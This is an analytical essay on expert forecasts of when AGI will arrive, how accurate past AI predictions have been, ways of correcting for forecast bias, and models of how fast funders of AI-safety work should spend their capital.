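These dates depend on a few inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its method and new models kept up the fast trend, Kokotajlo cut that to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. At a constant rate, ten doublings take 55 months on the old estimate and 40 on Kokotajlo's new one. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes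 about 1.6 doublings, or another six months at his new rate. The change in doubling time is based on measurements, but the lower horizon is a judgement about how long a task must be for success at it to mean that AI can run a software project.

By August, Kokotajlo was giving a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. METR then estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had about doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive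 in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. Their starting estimate is imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up of 1.3 times would be much weaker evidence of an early date. The blogger thezvi thinks they have gone somewhat too far, because small changes in how quickly progress accelerates make a large difference to the date. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the sudden shift in forecasts is people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months about their own pace.

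The dates here and in LEAP, 2027 and 2050, differ partly because they are for different milestones. The 2027 milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which doesn't have to be able to practise law or teach, and the company that builds it doesn't have to sell it.

### How much comes from definitions

The earliest date comes from the loosest definition in recent use. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% thought AGI had already arrived, according to Playtech. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so about two-thirds thought it had arrived or would within five years. LEAP's stricter definition required performance at the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation,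 and its experts gave that only about a 20% chance by 2039.

The definition may not account for all of that difference, because the respondents differed too. AI Impacts could isolate the effect of its wording only because it randomly assigned the questions within one sample, and nobody has yet tested Cybernews' definition that way on the LEAP panel.

Definitions don't fully explain why LEAP and AI Impacts got different dates. LEAP's AGI should come before HLMI because, unlike HLMI, it requires no physical work and can cost five times as much as human labour. Yet LEAP's experts put it later than 2042, the year AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI. The form of the question doesn't explain this either, since LEAP asked panellists for a year, and that form produced the earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys. LEAP also requires a commercial product and a majority vote, which may account for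 a few years. The rest could come from the choice of experts, or from a fuller definition that made panellists think about more of the hard cases, as the FAOL question seems to do.

### Who answers

People inside AI companies often expect faster progress than outside experts do. Portfolio reports that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respects expected AI research to be automated even sooner than it did. It counted this as weak evidence for an early date.

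Company insiders see models and internal results before anyone else does, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they also chose to work on building very capable AI, and many of them have a financial stake in it, which is a reason to doubt their forecasts. A similar doubt applies to a survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, conducted before a summit in February 2026. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, but people who expected AI to arrive late would have had less reason to be there.

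Forecasts of AGI don't get consistently earlier or later as forecasters' knowledge or skill increases. LEAP's superforecasters and AI experts are only three years apart on AGI, despite their very different backgrounds. Their agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both groups had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

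Forecasts also vary with where respondents studied. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Grace's *FAQ*, an account of the survey's methods, reports that people educated in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond in 2023. A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

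Some forecasters avoid polling people about AGI dates directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. Those estimates are later than the AI Futures Project's and earlier than LEAP's. Both methods still depend on definitions, because someone has to choose what counts as AGI in a market or how much computing power it needs.

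### What the forecasters disagree about

The largest disagreement about AI itself is over what happens after AI can do software work. LEAP's median expert gives an even chance that by 2030 a model will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The same panel puts AGI at least two decades later. The AI Futures Project considers METR's time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, and it now thinks that automated AI research and an intelligence explosion will probably both come in 2027. METR's measurements are compatible with both groups' forecasts.

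AI Impacts' respondents were closer to LEAP's view in 2023. Most took a feedback loop seriously but expected it to be slow. The median respondent gave about an even chance that Grace and colleagues' description of such a loop was broadly correct. In it, AI systems do nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that global technological progress would have sped up dramatically two years after HLMI, and a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people in every profession. For thirty years after HLMI, the figures were 80% and 60%.

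A pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came closer to testing directly whether AI that is good at research would speed up AI progress. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when the question assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. So they thought such a speed-up unlikely even if AI became very good at research. The report mentions some possible bottlenecks, such as research goals that are hard to define and the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

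Researchers also disagree about whether current methods are enough. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient. If the percentages are shares of the same 103 people, at least 19 of them must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will exist within five years, even though the need for a breakthrough is often given as a reason to expect a long wait. Some of these respondents may have answered carelessly, and others may think that breakthroughs now come quickly.

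How far AI will change society is a separate question. LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance that its impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, 24% that it will be comparable to agriculture, and 11% that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's, a decade before the panel's headline date for AGI. Many of these experts evidently think AI could transform the world without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, so a funder who expects no serious danger until AI meets that definition would be misusing their forecast.

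LEAP's panellists answered six months before METR published its findings about Anthropic. If they accept the AI Futures Project's reasoning, their next AGI dates should be far earlier. Panellists who accept METR's numbers and still answer 2050 must expect the speed-up in AI research to fade, or most professional work to be much harder to automate than software. The institute could ask them which they expect, and their answers would be more useful to a funder than another median date.

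## How accurate the experts have been, and how to correct for it

People who distrust early dates for advanced AI often say that AI researchers have always promised too much. To check this, Muehlhauser (2016) traced famous predictions back to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994.

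Some of the best-known examples are weaker than they look. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied having said it.

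In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and they were wrong. But 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50. After about 1973, Muehlhauser found, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier failures had made them cautious. The next wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was about programs for narrow commercial jobs. So most of the overpromising about human-level AI came from one generation, and later experts may have been too cautious.

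### Two rounds of the same survey

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander checked two AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers predicted when AI would reach the same 32 milestones, against events up to 2023. By his grading, the 2016 respondents predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Their median date for AI that could write a high-school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right.

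The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones had arrived before their median dates, and none could have been late yet because the earliest median date was 2024, which was still in the future. Eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. A well-calibrated panel should see that happen to only about three milestones in 32. Some had already happened before the survey went out, which may have confused respondents. But ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

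Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem. In the six years between the two rounds, the median forecast date for a typical milestone moved three years later. Someone who always answers "about six years" will seem accurate if the event comes seven years later but badly wrong if it comes the next month.

The 2016 survey's forecasts also look less accurate now than when they were scored. Its respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037, but AI was doing it by 2026.

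### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament that rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks:

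| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but how much better depends on whether these results count as four surprises or one. If the questions were unrelated, we could multiply the probabilities, and the actual results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models were improving. If we treat them as a single surprise, the results are less than three times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

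Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines for taking carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology more than insight into AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

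Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

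To learn whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust, the institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so a funder can't settle the argument over extinction risk by adopting the estimate of whoever forecast the benchmarks best. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

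### A year of forecasts by people who expected fast progress

In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, reports that half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. A sceptic would expect this group to overestimate progress.

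| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

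The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks and too high on one. On Cybench it was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to report that their models were good at hacking. Timing partly explains the FrontierMath result. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median forecast earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025.

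The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey form gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the combined figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have raised it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

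The same people overestimated public alarm, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. An earlier analysis at Open Philanthropy also found errors in both directions in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

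Respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. That makes sense, because someone can predict that scores will rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when machines will do every job.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened. In August 2025 he joined LEAP and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had come much closer months earlier, so others had anticipated at least the first year of this progress.

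Most forecasters expected models to reach a time horizon of three hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. Even the scenario *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. Overall, though, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

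Todd blames his misses on two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also underestimated gains at low scores. When a benchmark score is doubling at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks much smaller.

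Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But some of their public statements were far less accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Elon Musk promising digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", within that year or the next "for sure". It also quotes David Patterson saying there was "zero chance" that AI able to do all jobs would not arrive by the end of the following year. Neither has happened. Eric Schmidt's prediction in the same collection, of world-class AI mathematicians within about a year, was much closer. Todd's finding therefore depends on which statements are scored, and he chose the sample himself.

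### The open problem that was due in 2054

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports an earlier forecast, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the seven by 2040.

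Less than two years later, in September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. A month later OpenAI released the model's solutions to at least 372 other long-standing problems, as Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that two independent groups confirmed the computer-checked proof the next day.

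Other forecasters were surprised too. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the result after peer review, so its date should be somewhat later than a forecast for the proof itself. Human help did matter in these cases. Quanta Magazine reports that the Navier-Stokes work relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid had developed. The 17 Metaculus forecasters also gave more than a one-in-four chance of a solution before 2030, which the median alone does not show.

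Mathematics may be a special case, because a program can check each step of a proof and a model can keep trying until a proof passes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Overconfidence on both sides

Overconfidence is a different fault from underestimating, on average, how fast AI will progress. At the end of 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for 90% intervals, ranges that each person thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

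Before any of the answers were known, Carlini (2025) could show in *AI forecasting retrospective* that people were overconfident. Their ranges for the contest question were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Well-calibrated ranges would contain the result about nine times in ten. He found overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. A funder who learns that forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress should therefore be wary of becoming just as confident in an early date.

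### A worked correction

The simplest correction shortens the wait. If a panel answers in year s and gives a median date m, and past milestones have taken a share r of the time that forecasters expected, then

corrected date = s + r × (m − s)

In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI, 24 years away. If milestones arrive in half the expected time (r = 0.5), the corrected date is 2038. If they arrive in a quarter of the expected time, it is 2032.

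The record gives very different values of r:

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay (AI Impacts, 2016) | 7 years | 7 years | 1.0 |
| Simple sorting programs in Python (AI Impacts, 2016) | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 |
| Three-hour time horizon at 80% success (counted from August 2025) | 16 months | 8 months | 0.5 |
| Theorems worthy of top journals (AI Impacts, 2022) | 15 years | about 4 years | 0.3 |
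| Theorems worthy of top journals (AI Impacts, 2016) | 50 years | about 10 years | 0.2 |
| Famous open mathematics problem (AI Impacts, 2024) | about 29 years | under 2 years | 0.06 |
| Company leaders' statements, as scored by Todd | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 1.0 to 3.0 |

A half and a quarter are both plausible readings of this table, and it gives no reason to prefer either. The lowest value would put AGI in 2027 or 2028, and company leaders' forecasts would need to be moved later.

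### Why the correction is unsafe

The table contains only milestones that have already arrived, which makes forecasters seem to overestimate arrival times more than they do. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 100 milestones an even chance of arriving within ten years, and each milestone that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving every year. After four years, about 24 will have arrived. Anyone who scores only those 24 will find that each took 40% of the predicted time or less, and will wrongly conclude that the panel's forecasts were much too long.

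Questions that ask for a score on a fixed date avoid this problem. Forecasters underestimated progress on many of those questions too, including Todd's FrontierMath question, so the bias is real, but it may be smaller than the table suggests. The AI Digest's respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold in a year. At the actual growth rate, that took a little over nine months, which makes r about 0.8.

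A benchmark also covers much less than an occupation. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. LEAP's definition of AGI requires high performance in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation AI masters. If AI mastered 90% of these occupations in a quarter of the expected time and the rest on schedule, the date would still be 2050.

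Most of the misses also happened because language models improved unexpectedly fast at work with checkable answers. Because they share this cause, twenty such misses are weaker evidence that the next forecast will be wrong in the same direction than twenty independent misses would be. Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. Halving the predicted time until those effects would have made the forecasts worse.

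LEAP's experts may already have corrected their forecasts, since they gave their 2050 date in spring 2026, after seeing the surprises of 2025. Todd says that he had fixed both of his bad habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. A correction based on older forecasts could therefore adjust for the same errors twice, though the panel answered before the run of mathematical proofs.

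A multiplier also can't fix inconsistent answers. AI Impacts' latest dates are 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. Halving the waits gives about 2033 and 2061, which are still 28 years apart. It seems better to give 2038 and 2032 more weight than the panel does, without adopting either as a new median.

### Rules a careful reader can defend

Pooling forecasts is the correction with the best support. The tournament's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation, so a funder can add a trend line to the pool as another forecast. Another reason to include one is that pooling opinions can't remove an error they all share.

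In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so these systems make short-range predictions much cheaper to check. But funders mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as how much the risk would fall if they paid for a given programme. AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and nobody has yet shown that they have caught up.

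A forecast range should be wider than a single expert's, because experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that, across all its questions, experts' own uncertainty and their disagreements each account for roughly half of the total variation. Variances add, so the spread of the whole group is about √2, or 1.4, times that of a typical member. For AGI, the middle half of the median expert's forecast runs from 2039 to 2065, with a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Stretching both sides by 1.4 gives roughly 2034 to 2071. The median stays at 2050, but the date by which there is a one-in-four chance of AGI moves about five years earlier. This calculation is rough because the split between uncertainty and disagreement may be different for AGI. Carlini's results suggest that experts' own ranges are too narrow, which would justify stretching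 them further.

Forecasts that extend a trend are hard to beat, but the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. In early 2025, Todd had two and chose a midpoint between them. A funder can write down what each trend predicts and check a year later. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year, and if it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold. METR's margins of error are wide enough that a single new model might fit both trends, so the check needs several models. It also needs data that outsiders can examine, but according to Mother Jones, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on the grounds that the data could help competitors.

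Finally, forecasts of when AI will be able to do something should be kept separate from forecasts of when it will affect the economy. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He separately forecasts how long after that point AI will actually be doing half of such jobs, with a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. For comparison, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being useful in most jobs to being used in them.

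A funder who separates the forecast of AGI capability from the forecast of its widespread use can correct only the first, which has tended to be too late. If the capability date moves from 2050 to 2038 and the ten-year gap between the two stays the same, widespread use would come around 2048. The gap may be shorter than ten years, because people have underestimated company revenue, which is an economic measure. The capability date matters for the risk that a model escapes control during testing, whereas mass unemployment would come only after employers adopt the technology.

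## How much the expected date should change the rate of spending

No correction brings the expert forecasts close together, but a funder still has to choose a spending rate, the share of its capital it spends each year.

Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, tried several simple models of whether to give now or wait, and found that they didn't strongly favour either option. Waiting looked better when one donor acted alone, while giving now looked better if the movement was growing or other people were spending more.

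### The Cook and Corlouer model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much more detailed model. It treats all the money set aside for reducing AI risk as belonging to one funder, who decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Research means technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means control over how AGI is developed, which a funder might gain through policy work or personal connections.

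Unspent capital grows. If M is the funder's capital, r its growth rate, and x_R and x_I the year's spending on research and influence, then

yearly change in M = r × M − x_R − x_I

Cook and Corlouer start r at 20%, which is close to the recent growth of money committed to effective altruism, and let it fall towards 8.5%, the long-run return on American shares.

Spending adds to a stock of research, R, with steeply diminishing returns:

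yearly change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research, and doubling the research takes ten times the money. A funder who spends $100 million a year for ten years therefore gets five times as much research as one who spends $1 billion in a single year, ignoring interest. The last term reduces the value of existing research by 3% each year as it goes out of date.

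Influence has an exponent of 0.2 and fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

When AGI arrives, the two stocks determine how prepared the funder is:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

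The weights make research somewhat more important than influence, and the exponents make each a poor substitute for the other. The chance that AGI goes well then follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steeply the chance rises around it. Extra preparation helps most near S₀ and does little for a funder far below or far above that level.

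The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises the discounted chance of success, summed over all possible years of arrival:

U = Σ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t)

where p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year t. The last factor discounts later years by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work useless first. Money left over when AGI arrives counts for nothing.

### What the model recommends

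Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases, combining three median dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived immediately, it would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy cases, 10% in the medium cases and 4% in the hard cases. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
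| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

These figures are approximate. Elsewhere in the same write-up, the hard case gets 6% for 2040, and 6.5% or 9% for 2050.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. About half of the recommended spending goes on influence, which leaves roughly 2.5 to 17.5% of capital a year for research.

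A harder alignment problem calls for faster spending if AGI is expected soon, but slower spending if it is expected late. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat lower part of the curve, where a little more preparation barely helps. If it has decades, it can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part, but with only eight years it has to start building up preparation immediately.

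The gains from following the best schedule are moderate. In most cases it does 5 to 15% better than spending only each year's investment growth. Its advantage over spending a constant 4% a year ranges from 1.55%, in the hard case with a 2050 median, to 39.3%, in the medium case with a 2030 median. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise a 30% chance of success to 33%.

Cook and Corlouer also found that, on their central inputs, 10% more capital raises the discounted chance of success by 4.7%, and 50% more raises it by 22%. Choosing the best schedule instead of the investment-growth rule therefore helps about as much as having 10 to 35% more capital.

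The case for very fast spending weakens when the funder is unsure of the inputs. In November 2022 Cook drew nearly all of them at random and looked for spending rules that worked well across the resulting scenarios. The best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best two-stage rule was about 8% until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary, but these rates are near the bottom of the 5 to 35% range.

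A second version of the model replaces money with the field's capacity, including its people, their skills and the trust they have earned. The funder can build capacity or use it up on work that helps immediately. With a median date of 2030, the funder in the model uses up 5 to 10% of capacity a year, and with later dates at most about 3%. The lower rate doesn't mean the funder should hold cash, because building capacity also costs money.

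### Why Dickens's model recommended less

Dickens built a separate model of how the expected date of AGI affects spending on safety research. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend and invests the rest. The funder doesn't know in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. The model assumes that everyone dies if the funder hasn't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and that all goes well otherwise.

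In this model, too, the funder should spend faster when AGI is expected sooner, but the rates are far lower. With a median date ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that. With a median around 2050, the rate peaks at 3%. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Much of the difference comes from how the model values leftover money. In Dickens's model, a funder that survives the arrival of AGI gets welfare equal to the logarithm of its remaining capital, so spending more on research leaves it with less welfare if it survives. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the funder spent a much larger share of its capital each decade, sometimes all of it.

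How much a funder should spend before AGI arrives can depend strongly on the value of the money left over. Suppose a funder has 100, AGI is about to arrive, and the chance of success is proportional to the square root of research spending. If leftover money is worthless, the funder should spend all 100. If success is worth the natural logarithm of what remains, it should spend 64. The answer also depends on the units. Counting the same fortune as a million instead of 100 raises the best share to spend to 86%, because it makes survival worth more compared with extinction, which scores zero. To use such a model, a funder has to decide how much its savings would add to a good future.

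One reader objected that if friendly AGI leads to an immensely valuable future, a foundation's savings will hardly matter, so the foundation should just maximise the chance of reaching that future. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI. He had given leftover money a value because the case for faster spending would look trivial if the funder had no other use for the money. Cook guesses that capital probably won't be useful after superintelligence, which makes it sensible to give more aggressively. MacAskill expects money to do a great deal of good during or after an intelligence explosion, and anyone who agrees has more reason to accept Dickens's assumption that leftover money has value.

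The models differ in two other assumptions. Dickens assumes a funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so the funder loses nothing by waiting and then spending a fortune at once. Cook and Corlouer assume that spending so much at once is very wasteful, which is why their funder spends at least 5% a year even when AGI is probably decades away. They also assume much faster capital growth than Dickens, who generally expects about 5% a year after inflation. When they tested slower growth, the recommended spending rate fell.

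Dickens has since dropped the assumption about leftover money. In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* (May 2026), he plans his own giving assuming that money won't matter after the "singularity", when AI transforms the world. He wants to give the same amount every year until then. If he knew the singularity was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if he knew it was ten years away, he would give 10%. If he thought the two equally likely, he would put half his money into each plan, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

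For a full range of dates, the rule becomes

share given in year k = Σ p(T) / T, over all T from k onwards

where p(T) is the chance that the singularity is T years away. Early dates weigh heavily in this sum, because 1/T is large when T is small. A donor certain of seven years would give about 14% a year, but with a median of seven years and a realistic spread, Dickens's rule starts at around 20%.

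The rule spreads money across possible dates without calculating what the money achieves, and it leaves out investment growth. It still suggests how much the recommended spending rate depends on leftover money, since Dickens's earlier model gave only 5% for a median date three years later.

### An example with two dates

A hypothetical example shows how the date affects the best amount to spend. A funder has 100 for research, and advanced AI arrives at either an early or a late date. Unspent money grows by half before the late date. If the funder spends x early and the rest later, its total research spending by the late date is x + 1.5(100 − x), or 150 − 0.5x. Success is proportional to the square root of total research spending. If p is the chance of early arrival, the funder should choose x to maximise

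p√x + (1 − p)√(150 − 0.5x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 150p² / (0.25(1 − p)² + 0.5p²)

The best amount to spend early is about 7 when p is 10%, 33 when it is 20%, and 81 when it is 30%. Once p reaches a third, the funder should spend everything early.

The right amount to spend therefore changes more than elevenfold when the chance of early arrival triples. But a funder who gets the amount somewhat wrong loses very little. If p is 20% and the funder spends 55 instead of 33, it loses about 0.5% of the success it could have had. The next table shows the loss from acting on the wrong probability.

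| Funder acts as if p is | Loss if p is really 10% | Loss if p is really 20% | Loss if p is really 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (spends 7) | none | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 20% (spends 33) | 1.7% | none | 2.1% |
| 30% (spends 81) | 7.5% | 2.1% | none |

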